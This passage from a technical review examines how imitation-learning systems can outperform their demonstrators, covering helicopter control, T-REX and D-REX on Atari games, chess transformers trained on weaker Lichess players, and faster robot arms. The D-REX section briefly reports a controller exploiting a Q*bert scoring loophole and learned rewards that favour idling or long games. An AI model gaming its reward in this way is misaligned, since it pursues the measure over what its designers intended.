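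According to the 2008 abstract, the helicopter's performance exceeded the pilot's demonstrations in all cases. The claim is weaker in the same paper's introduction and in the 2010 account, which both say that the controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better. Neither paper gives a number for this comparison. Abbeel and colleagues plot three of the pilot's flights of each manoeuvre with a representative autonomous flight, which usually stays closer to the target path. They add that the pilot agreed the controller had flown better than he could in his demonstrations.

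Both papers report that the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres during rolls in place, compared with 4.6 metres under the researchers' own earlier controller, which used a hand-written path. This is easy to mistake for a comparison with the pilot.

It would be unfair to judge the pilot by how closely he followed the estimated path, since he never saw it. Staying in one place during a flip is a fairer standard because he was trying to do that. His own verdict is useful evidence, although he was a member of the team and had built the helicopter. The controller does seem to have outperformed him, but by an unknown amount. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the estimated path, because the new path and the local models were introduced together, replacing the old path and the old model.

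In two manoeuvres from the later account, the researchers' own additions are easier to see. One is auto-rotation, an emergency landing with the engine off. For the critical part, when the helicopter brakes just above the ground, Abbeel and colleagues slowed down the pilot's best recording so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed. The helicopter landed without damage all 25 times. The other is "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning at more than 300 degrees per second. The pilot demonstrated only the flips, and the researchers added the spin to the recorded flips by designing a controller that managed the rotor's tilt separately from the spin.

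### Learning a score from ranked play

The helicopter method needs a pilot whose flights scatter around a good one, because if every demonstration is poor, the path it infers from them is poor too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, or Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, which instead uses the differences between poor demonstrations. Somebody ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, a program looks for what increases along the ranking, and a controller then pursues more of it.

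A neural network gives each screen of the game a reward, and a run's total S is the sum of the rewards of its screens. For every pair in which run j ranks above run i, the loss is

−log [ exp(S_j) / (exp(S_i) + exp(S_j)) ].

The fraction is the predicted probability that run j is the better one. If the network gives the better run a total of 3 and the worse run a total of 1, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are swapped, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the rewards of screens typical of better runs. A reward of zero for every screen fits any unranked behaviour, but the ranking rules it out because it would rate every pair of runs as equal.

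The demonstrations are not used after this. A controller learns by reinforcement to maximise the learned score over 50 million frames, about 230 hours of play at the console's normal speed.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, a standard set of tests in reinforcement learning. The demonstrators were programs at different stages of training on the real game score, and the researchers used that score to rank 12 of their demonstrations. The network's input was only the game images, with the score and number of lives covered up. Each T-REX figure in the table is an average over 30 plays by the best of three training runs.

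| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A version of behavioural cloning, also trained without recorded actions, scored below the average demonstration in every game. The gain therefore came from the ranking, which added information about the real score, and from the practice that followed. The ranking added only a little information, since 12 runs form just 66 pairs.

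The demonstrations were also very weak. Those in an earlier study by Ibarz and colleagues, which Brown and colleagues use for comparison, were on average 38 times better. The best Seaquest demonstration in that study scored 101,120, far above T-REX's 747. The study's learner also received 3,400 comparisons between runs, yet it beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. A weak demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, so the number of wins is a poor measure of skill unless we also know how good the demonstrations were.

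Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings of human novices playing five games, again ranked by the real score. T-REX beat the best human run in Q*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360). The wins are over particular beginners, who had practised for far less than 230 hours.

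Outside observers can supply the ranking without a score counter. In another test, crowd workers read a short description of the aim, watched pairs of the programs' runs and said which was better. Their majority verdicts matched the real score 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where only 63% of the verdicts were right. In Enduro, a racing game where 59% were right, it scored almost nothing.

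Someone can introduce a new scoring standard by ranking old recordings on something the players ignored, provided the recordings differ in that respect. Brown and colleagues did not try this. In all their experiments, the ranking reflected the score the demonstrators were already pursuing.

### Making the ranking with noise

Rankings take effort, and people may find it hard to order runs of similar quality. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for them with a method called D-REX, which generates its own ranked runs:

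1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Let it play with a chosen share of its actions replaced by random ones. For the Atari games, the shares were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each level.
3. Rank a run with fewer random actions above one with more.
4. Learn a score from this ranking and train a controller on it, as in T-REX.

The method assumes that the clone plays better than chance and gets worse as more of its actions are random. In tests on nine tasks, performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased. The learned score rewards behaviour that becomes less common with more noise. If a racing car leaves the road more often in noisier runs, for example, leaving the road lowers the score. The colour of the sky need not affect the score if it is the same at every noise level.

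Adding noise also disrupts the demonstrator's bad habits. If a driver always brakes at green lights, the noisier runs contain less of this braking. D-REX ranks those runs lower, so its learned score may treat braking at green lights as good. D-REX is therefore better suited to random errors than to systematic ones. It also can't take account of a new standard as T-REX could, because its ranking only reflects how far a run is from what the demonstrator usually did.

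### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner that infers a score is certain to beat its demonstrator. Suppose the learned score is a weighted sum of features, which may themselves come from a neural network, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most one. The learner outperforms the demonstrations on average if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2E/(1 − γ).

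- J(best) is the real score of the best possible policy, and J(demonstrations) is the average real score of the demonstrations.
- d is the largest difference on any feature between the best policy's total and the learner's.
- E is the largest error that the learned score makes in any single situation.
- γ is the discount factor, a number just below one. A reward received t steps later counts γ^t times as much as one received now.

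The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible performance by more than the right-hand side, which is the most the learner can fall short. The difference between the learner's features and the best policy's can lower the learner's score by at most d, because the weights are limited. The errors in the learned score add up to at most E + γE + γ²E + …, which is E/(1 − γ). This amount is doubled because the learned score may undervalue the best policy by that much and overvalue the learner's policy by the same amount.

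Suppose γ is 0.99, the learned score is never wrong by more than 0.01, and d is 0.5. The learner is then at most 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 points below the best policy. If the demonstrations are 3 points below the best policy, the learner outperforms them by at least half a point. If they are only 2 points below it, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner outperforms them, although it may.

The condition is useful mainly for showing what matters, because nobody can check it without knowing the real score, and E covers every possible situation, including those that no demonstration reached. Rankings aren't part of the condition and matter only because they can make the learned score more accurate. Brown and colleagues show that in an idealised case, where comparisons are random and correct, each comparison halves the set of possible weights, so seven would eliminate more than 99% of it. Comparisons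 made by adding noise to a single clone don't meet those assumptions.

### How much the demonstrations contributed

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. Partly trained programs provided the demonstrations. In the two simulated robot tasks, a hopping robot scored 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, and a running robot scored 973, compared with 188. The other seven tasks were Atari games. For these, Brown and colleagues also trained a controller without the demonstrations, as a control, giving it one point for every moment it stayed in the game.

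| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | Survival reward | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 30 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 86 | 134 | 83 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 624 | 1,123 |

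In three of the six games that D-REX won, the survival reward alone was enough to beat the best demonstration. Syed and Schapire's driving experiment is open to a similar doubt, since their method did just as well without its bad demonstrator. But D-REX scored higher than the survival reward in all six games, so the learned score did add something. The clearest evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where the survival reward was useless because a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

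Some D-REX controllers also did nothing, staying at the start screen because the learned scores often gave a small positive reward for staying alive. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings in which the player did nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this gives the method some knowledge of the task. The controller with the huge Q*bert score had found a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points.

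The clones mostly scored near the average demonstration or below it, as expected of copies. The exception was Q*bert, where the clone beat even the best demonstration. In Pong, the steps after cloning made performance worse, since the clone scored 8.6 and the controller trained on the learned score got only −9.5.

### When the learned score points the wrong way

In Pong, a pattern that holds in poor play can reverse in good play. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points. Someone who loses 21–0 plays 21 rallies, while someone who loses 21–15 plays 36, so among losing players a longer game is a sign of better play. Among winning players it is a sign of worse play, since a 21–0 win also takes only 21 rallies. All the Pong demonstrations for T-REX were losses. Brown and colleagues found that its learned score favoured long, close games, and the controller ended with an average score of −2,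 close to the longest game possible. This beat the best demonstration, at −6, but the learned score gave the controller little incentive to win.

To test whether the learned score extrapolated beyond the demonstrations, the Atari study compared it with the real game score on runs much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. The Q*bert controller still outscored its demonstrator by a large margin. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. A controller that practices a lot with a poor learned score can therefore get a high real score partly by luck.

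T-REX failed outright in three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. All three involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. T-REX also failed with one set of demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot. The robot it trained covered a distance of 7, compared with 55 in the best demonstration. The learned score matched the real one less closely for this robot than for the two others tested.

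Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, explain poor demonstrations differently. They assume that people misjudge how good each action is by a random amount that changes from one decision to the next, so a demonstrator chooses good actions more often than bad ones. They derive a condition for beating such a demonstrator that doesn't require the score to be a weighted sum. Like the D-REX condition, it roughly requires that the demonstrator be poor enough and the learned score accurate enough.

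Huo and colleagues modified D-REX to use the size of the difference in noise as well as its direction. D-REX treats a pair of runs with 5% and 95% random actions the same as a pair with 25% and 50%. The modified version requires a gap in learned score about twice as large for the first pair as for the second before it counts the two predictions as equally good. It beat the best demonstration on nine of 12 tasks, where the demonstrators were again partly trained programs.

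They also measured how well the learned scores correlated with the real ones on five simulated robots. The first two columns below give this correlation on the original demonstrations and on a better program's runs, which the learner had not seen. The last two give the real scores of the trained controller and of a plain clone.

| Robot | Match on demonstrations | Match on better runs | Controller | Clone |
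|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | .78 | .90 | 1,107 | 393 |
| Hopping | .99 | −.62 | 2,809 | 973 |
| Four-legged | .83 | .96 | 613 | 697 |
| Walking | .88 | −.12 | 1,826 | 233 |
| Humanoid | .58 | .96 | 634 | 201 |

For the hopping robot, a learned score ranked the demonstrations almost perfectly but ranked the better runs roughly in reverse. D-REX had the same problem more severely, with correlations of .99 on the demonstrations and −.91 on the better runs. A good fit to poor demonstrations is therefore no evidence that a score will rank better runs correctly.

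Yet the hopping robot's controller scored nearly three times as much as the clone, while the four-legged robot's controller, whose learned score extrapolated very well, did worse than the clone. The hopping robot's learned score may have ranked all the better runs above the poor ones and misjudged only the order among the better runs. Training could then improve a poor controller a great deal before errors in the score began to matter. The four-legged robot's controller may have reached situations that appear in neither set of test runs, where a score that is accurate on both sets can still be wrong. Correlations on recorded runs can reveal a bad score, but they can't establish that training on a score will be safe.

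### Exploration and supplied rewards

Learned scores are not the only way to get beyond a demonstrator without being told the real score. Zhao and colleagues, who argue that a learner must explore to outperform its expert, built exploration into the training reward. Their learner receives three kinds of reward:

- **Imitation.** A second program tries to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner earns more when its behaviour looks like the demonstrator's.
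- **Coverage.** The learner earns a bonus for situations that it has rarely visited itself. This gives the second program more varied examples and may help the learner to reach the demonstrator's level.
- **Curiosity.** A model trained on the demonstrations predicts what will happen next, and the learner earns more when the prediction is wrong. This rewards it for going where the demonstrator did not.

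With the curiosity reward, copying the demonstrator exactly is no longer the best solution to the training problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that a theoretical version of their method approaches the best solution, but the proof concerns the combined reward, not the real score. They conjectured that the combination would lead to better performance than the expert's, and supported this with experiments on Atari games and simulated robots.

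The gain over the expert in this case comes from exploration, and it depends on curiosity going with a high score. That happens in many games because a player who makes progress sees new things, while a player who dies returns to familiar ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may pursue an objective that the demonstrations don't imply. Huo and colleagues tested an earlier method that relied on curiosity alone. It averaged 18,200 in the fighting game Kung Fu Master, about twice the clone's 8,785, but scored 0.5 in Enduro, where the clone scored 113.5. If a new standard had nothing to do with novelty, there would be no reason to expect an improvement.

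Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, took the more direct approach of giving the learner the real reward. Their learner is shown the situations an expert passed through but not the expert's actions, which it infers from its own experience of where each action leads. A confidence measure then determines whether it learns from the expert's record or from its own attempts, so it can stop following an expert it has surpassed.

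Imitation helps this learner learn faster, and the reward allows it to surpass the expert. It earned up to 130% more total reward than DQN, a standard reinforcement learner that had no expert to watch. That figure measures how much the expert's record added to learning from reward, not how far the learner exceeded the expert. A second version handles experts whose available actions differ from the learner's, as when a surgical robot learns from a human surgeon. It learned up to 64% faster than the methods it was compared with.

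Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis state that imitation has no way to exceed the expert's limitations without a real reward or some other correcting signal. D-REX uses no human rankings, but it does have a correcting signal, which consists of the assumption that random play is worse than the demonstrator's and a few recordings of a player doing nothing.

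## Chess models trained on the games of weaker players

Rankings, curiosity bonuses and real rewards all give a learner information that its demonstrations leave out. Researchers can use chess to test imitation without them. Online players leave complete records of their games, and a rating system measures how well each of them plays. The players are also trying to win, which is the standard used to judge the model trained on their games, so there is no need to estimate how well they would have done under a different one.

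Zhang and colleagues, who proved that an exact copy of several people can't beat the best of them, trained chess models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They started with about a billion games from January to October 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, put the mean Lichess rating at 1525, with 5% of people below 1000. The 1000 model therefore learned from some of the weakest players on the site, and the 1500 model from players up to about the average.

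Each model was a 50-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It learned to predict written game records one character at a time, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The records included the result of each game, but training used it only as text to predict, not as a reward. During play, the models chose moves without searching through possible replies.

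### From 1000 points to about 1500

Zhang and colleagues rated the models in two stages. They first had Stockfish, a strong chess program, play several hundred games at three reduced levels against bots that already had Lichess ratings. These games gave the three levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, give or take about 50 points. Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each level.

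At a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. At a temperature of one, where a model follows its learned probabilities, neither exceeded its ceiling. The 1500 model did not exceed its ceiling even at low temperature.

The standard rating formula gives a player who is d points ahead an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 450 points gives an expected score of 93%, so the 1000 model should easily beat everyone it learned from. None of those people played against it, and its rating can be compared with theirs only indirectly, through two sets of programs, but an error of 50 points at each stage would not close a gap of 450.

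A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. This rule probably held the models back at low temperature, because at a temperature of 0.001 the five attempts are nearly always the same. The people, however, were playing against a clock and the models were not. Some of the mistakes that the models avoided presumably came from haste, and the same players might also have beaten their ratings with an hour to think.

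### A few positions make most of the difference

If a model gives move i the probability p_i, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the moves. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As τ approaches zero, the most probable move takes everything. The chess models apply the formula to each character of a move, which has much the same effect.

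To see what this does in a game, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's lowest level. At each of the model's turns, about 38 per game, they also sampled 100 moves from it at a temperature of one. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
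|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions but more than five points in a few. This fits the way weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making a large mistake such as giving away a queen. The model blundered less at the lower temperature, but it still missed Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time.

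*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives a separate measure of how much unlikely moves weaken play. It compares versions of a chess network that plays without search. When the versions always played their top moves, their ratings were within about 30 points of one another. When they sampled their moves, the ratings spread over about 670 points, and the versions with the most concentrated probabilities did best.

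### Three players and a vote

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote among the players. Suppose three players face a position with one good move, which each of them finds 45% of the time. The other 55% of the time, each player makes the same mistake, but a different one from the other two players. Their pooled games then contain the good move 45% of the time and each mistake about 18% of the time. A model trained on these games plays the good move 45% of the time at a temperature of one, 67% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero.

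Pooling the players' games is essential here because each player's most common move is a mistake. A model trained on only one player's games and sampled at low temperature would play that mistake every time.

If all three players make the same mistake, the pooled record contains the good move 45% of the time and the mistake 55% of the time. A copy sampled at temperature one still matches the players, but at 0.5 it plays the good move only 40% of the time, and near zero it almost never does. Abreu and colleagues call this kind of improvement "skill denoising" and likewise say that it requires uncorrelated errors.

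A vote that helps can still fall short of the best voter, as the pooled judgment of Goldberg's psychologists did.

### What the theorems cover

The theory behind the experiment has four propositions about a copy trained on unlimited data from experts who all face the same positions. The first is that a copy at temperature one can't beat the best expert, and the other three concern lower temperatures.

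As the temperature falls towards zero, the copy's score approaches that of a policy that always plays the most common move. If that policy beats the best expert, every copy with a low enough temperature does too. If it doesn't, there is no such guarantee, though a moderate temperature may still work. Suppose a player finds the right move 70% of the time in half of all positions and 49% of the time in the other half, and always makes the same wrong move in a given position when they miss it. The player is right 59.5% of the time on average. A copy that always plays the most common move is right only in the first half of positions, so it scores 50%. At a temperature of 0.5, the copy scores 84% in the first half and 48% in the second, for an average of 66%.

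The remaining propositions describe cases in which the most common move is certain to be right. One is the single expert whose errors are spread evenly over all the moves, and the other is a group of specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in some positions and at random in the rest. Suppose there are three specialists, for openings, middlegames and endgames, and that each stage makes up a third of the positions and every position has 20 legal moves. Each specialist is then right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/20, or about 37%, of the time. In an endgame, the pooled record also contains the right move about 37% of the time, but each of the other 19 moves only about 3% of the time, because the other two specialists choose at random among all 20. A low-temperature copy plays the most common move, so it is always right.

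Real players do not choose at random in positions they don't understand. If the other two specialists both chose the same tempting but wrong move 60% of the time, that move would make up 40% of the pooled record and the right move about 35%.

The propositions also assume that every expert has some policy for every position, and that the test resembles the training data. Chess fits these assumptions poorly. After about move 15, most positions in the data occur only once, so there is only one recorded move and no majority choice to find. The model has to estimate what many players would have done from what a few did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. In a map of the model's internal representations, positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together, although the model was never given those chances in training.

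### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players' choices were less varied. In their account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes more random errors, but random errors don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 would then have the same gaps in their knowledge, which voting can't fill.

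They tested this by measuring how varied the recorded moves were in common positions. The measure is entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if they split evenly over all legal moves. With 20 legal moves, an even split between two of them gives 0.23. Variety was highest in the data for the 1000 model and lowest in the data for the 1500 model, as it should be if the explanation is right.

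This is fairly weak support. It consists of three data sets, and the measurement only included positions with more than 100 recorded moves. These are mostly openings and some endgames, whereas many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame. The measure also doesn't distinguish random errors from a choice between two equally good openings. Finally, the three models had different ceilings to pass, so if something else had limited them all to about 1500, the 1000 and 1300 models would still have passed theirs and the 1500 model would not.

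The Maia models show a similar pattern. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their co-workers trained nine networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, to predict the moves of Lichess players. Each network learned from roughly 12 million games and also plays without search. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that every version plays above the level it learned from. It compares the 1100 version to a committee of players who "average out their idiosyncratic mistakes".

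The bots' ratings support this at the bottom of the range but not at the top. The 1100 version's Lichess profile shows a blitz rating of 1459, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports an earlier rating of 1487. The 1900 version's profile shows 1686, more than 200 points below the players it copies. The comparison is rough because the training data also included slower games, which Lichess rates separately. Still, the two versions' ratings differ by only 227 points, although the players they learned from were 800 points apart.

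A possible reason is that players at different levels often have the same favourite move but differ in how reliably they play it. A model trained to imitate them loses much of that difference if it always plays the favourite. Lichess' *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* describes tests in which the Maia versions for different levels usually either all found the right move or all made a mistake.

The most probable move for a weak player is sometimes a serious error, and a low-temperature copy of weak players would repeat it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses Maia-2, a later model that can imitate any of 11 skill levels, to collect positions where its predicted move changes from a poor one at low levels to the best one at high levels. In 1.15 million of these positions, the move predicted for the weakest players reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers selected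 these positions, so the count doesn't measure how common such errors are.

### Copies of stronger players

Strong players also calculate several moves ahead. A network without search can't do this in the same way, so it has to recognise the right move from the position alone. If it often fails, a network trained on strong players' games loses more through copying errors than it gains by avoiding the players' random mistakes.

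Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, provides the best evidence for this. He trained a 210-million-parameter network on about a billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher, then continued with games between players rated at least 2200. From that model he made networks that imitate 14 individuals, ten current top players and four historical ones. All of these networks played their most probable legal move against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. Stockfish's scale differs from Lichess's, so the numbers below can be compared with one another but not with the ratings above.

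The network trained on players above 1800 was rated 1837, and the one trained further on players above 2200 was rated 1890. The copies of the top players were rated between 1850 and 1910. A rating of 1910 means scoring about 37% against this opponent, which a leading grandmaster should beat almost every time. Judged by how much its prediction loss fell, the copy of Hikaru Nakamura came closest to its player's choices, but it was the weakest of the 14. Perhaps some of his moves only work for someone who has calculated what comes next.

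Badanin also tested Zhang and colleagues' 1500 model. It rated 1733, and the network trained on players above 1800 scored 86.5% against it over 1,000 games. Removing random errors from average players' games did not make up for having weaker players to copy here. The test can't show whether the 1500 model beats its own demonstrators, because their ratings are on a different scale. Another network of the same size, which also reads games as text one character at a time, rated 1873, so the 1500 model's size and text-only input probably don't explain why it was no stronger.

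A small amount of search closes much of the gap between strong players and models trained to imitate them. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games to predict moves, thinking times and results. They then let it search ahead, using its own predictions to judge the positions it reached. It searched more where a person would think for longer. On Lichess, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Allie and other bots. With this search, Allie's strength was within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average, and it played about as well as players rated 2500, around grandmaster level. When it instead sampled moves from its learned probabilities without search, it matched its opponents' strength much less closely, so it needed search as well as imitation to match grandmasters.

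### Giving better players more weight

A vote counts a beginner's move as much as an expert's. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, therefore estimate how skilled each demonstrator is while learning the policy. Their method, ILEED, needs to know who made each recorded decision but not who is good. It assumes that demonstrator i, in situation s, chooses action a with probability

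π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / n.

Here π* is the policy of an ideal expert, n is the number of possible actions, and ρ_i(s) is demonstrator i's skill in situation s, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for the expert's policy. Training adjusts π* and the skill levels together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

In an example from the paper, one demonstrator chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Behavioural cloning averages the two and learns to choose the first action 60% of the time. ILEED can model the second demonstrator as following the first one's policy a seventh of the time and choosing at random the rest of the time, so it learns the 80% policy. If the second demonstrator is better in another situation, ILEED learns from that person there. It aims to match the better demonstrator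 in each situation, which is the stricter benchmark from the exam with the lawyer and the cryptographer.

Here, a demonstrator counts as skilled if, under the model, guessing doesn't account for their choices. If most demonstrators regularly make the same mistake, the method can rate them as skilled and the one person who avoids it as a guesser. Consistency is also a doubtful sign of skill, since it was unrelated to accuracy among Goldberg's psychologists.

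ILEED did beat its best demonstrator in a simulation. Beliaev and colleagues put three small navigation tasks in a row and used three programs as demonstrators. Each program was good at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the others. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 points out of a possible 1, behavioural cloning 0.10 and ILEED 0.70. ILEED's advantage disappeared when the demonstrators acted well half of the time outside their specialities, with the best one averaging 0.90 and ILEED 0.86.

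The chess results are much less impressive. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million Lichess games and sorted the players into five groups by rating. The method ranked the groups in the right order without seeing the ratings, although it could barely separate the top two. It played poorly, worsening its position by an average of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for behavioural cloning and 12.30 for random moves. These averages count a forced checkmate as a loss of 100 pawns, so a few very bad moves dominate them. The network had only eight units in each hidden layer, and Beliaev and colleagues had not expected it to play well. They did not compare its play with that of the human players.

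In chess, skill usually doesn't have to be estimated because the players' ratings are known. Allie and the newer Maia models take these ratings as an input, so a user can ask for the moves of a player rated 2500. This selects better demonstrators from the data, which is different from outperforming the demonstrators available.

### Human games and self-play

Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and that they saw no sign of new abstract reasoning. A vote can only choose among moves that the voters make, or that the model expects them to make.

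AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows how much a network trained by imitation can improve when it is then trained to win. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players. It then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to make winning moves more likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original when neither searched ahead. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go from self-play alone.

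*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it uses the same network design for both kinds of training. One set of networks learned from human games. The largest, Maia-3, correctly predicts the move a person played 57.1% of the time, a record. Another network learned from games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, had played against itself. Combined with Leela's search, networks of this design won several computer tournaments in which Stockfish took part.

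Both kinds of network learned by predicting recorded moves, so the second is also a copy. It copies a search guided by an earlier network, and such a search usually finds better moves than that network's first choice. In Leela's full training process, each new network learns from the search and then makes the next search stronger, while game results correct its evaluation of positions. Training on a human database lacks this feedback because the players don't improve when a network learns to predict their moves.

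## Robot arms that finish faster than the people who taught them

People who teach a robot arm, unlike the chess players, are rarely trying to be fast, which is the standard researchers later apply. They usually steer the arm remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records what they do. According to *VOLT* (2026), experts do this slowly and cautiously because careful recordings produce a better controller. The equipment also slows them down. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience struggled to move the arms as fluently as their own hands. Their view was partly blocked, they had no sense of touch, the arms were not shaped like theirs, and the system responded with a delay.

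A clone inherits its demonstrator's slow pace, which is a systematic error if the new standard counts time. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how far this pace falls below the arm's limit in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*. On a standard set of simulated tasks, human operators used a third to two thirds of the movement that the arm's controls allow per step, while a program doing the same tasks used nearly all of it. The operators also moved about as slowly far from the object as close to it, so their caution was not limited to the delicate parts of the task.

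### Why a clone fails when it runs faster

The obvious way to speed up a cloned policy is to send its commands to the arm at a higher rate, without changing the policy itself. A typical policy takes camera images and the arm's position as input and outputs a chunk, a short list of target positions. A separate program, the motor controller, computes the forces needed to move the arm to each target. Doubling the rate halves the time the arm has to reach each target.

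Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, describe what goes wrong at higher speed. Motor controllers for teleoperation are often soft, so the arm is pleasant to steer but trails behind its targets. When the arm moves faster, it trails by a different amount, and the policy receives camera images and position readings unlike those in the recordings. Its next chunk may then not match the last one, making the arm jerk. The policy also needs time to compute each chunk, and a fast arm can use up its targets and stop before new ones arrive. Objects also behave differently, and in one simulated task a fast arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

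The gain in speed can be small even in runs that succeed. Li and colleagues doubled the size of the movements commanded by a clone that moves a can from one bin to another. Its successful runs were only 13% shorter, and its success rate fell by 26 percentage points. The clone was already commanding nearly the largest possible movements while carrying the can, so the motor controller cut off most of the increase there. The increase took full effect only during the slow approach and grasp, where precision matters most.

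Training a new clone on sped-up recordings runs into the same limit. In these simulations, the arm can move at most 5 cm in each direction per step. If an operator moved 3 cm in each of two steps, merging the steps produces a command to move 6 cm, but the arm moves only 5 cm. The new clone is therefore trained on a position that the arm doesn't reach. When Li and colleagues sped up the can recordings evenly by 1.5 times, 30% of the merged commands exceeded the limit, and clones trained on these recordings succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 92% at normal speed. At double speed, 60% of the merged commands exceeded the limit and clones succeeded 60% of the time. At triple speed, the figures were 72% and 1%.

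A faster arm can get less done if it fails more often, because failed attempts also take time. The normal-speed clone took 110 steps when it succeeded, and the clone trained at double speed took 83. If failures last as long as successes, the normal-speed clone moves 8.4 cans per 1,000 steps and the faster one moves 7.2.

### SAIL and DemoSpeedup

SAIL makes a clone run faster through several changes to the policy and the robot's software:

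1. Train the policy to predict the positions the arm actually reached in the recordings, not the ones the operator commanded. The reached positions depend less on the lag of the original motor controller.
2. Replace the soft motor controller with a stiffer one that follows its targets closely.
3. Make each new chunk continue the previous one, unless the arm has strayed so far from its targets that the previous chunk is a poor guide.
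4. Slow down where the recorded paths are intricate or the gripper is about to open or close, and speed up elsewhere.
5. Keep following the old chunk while the policy computes the next, and cap the speed so that the targets never run out.

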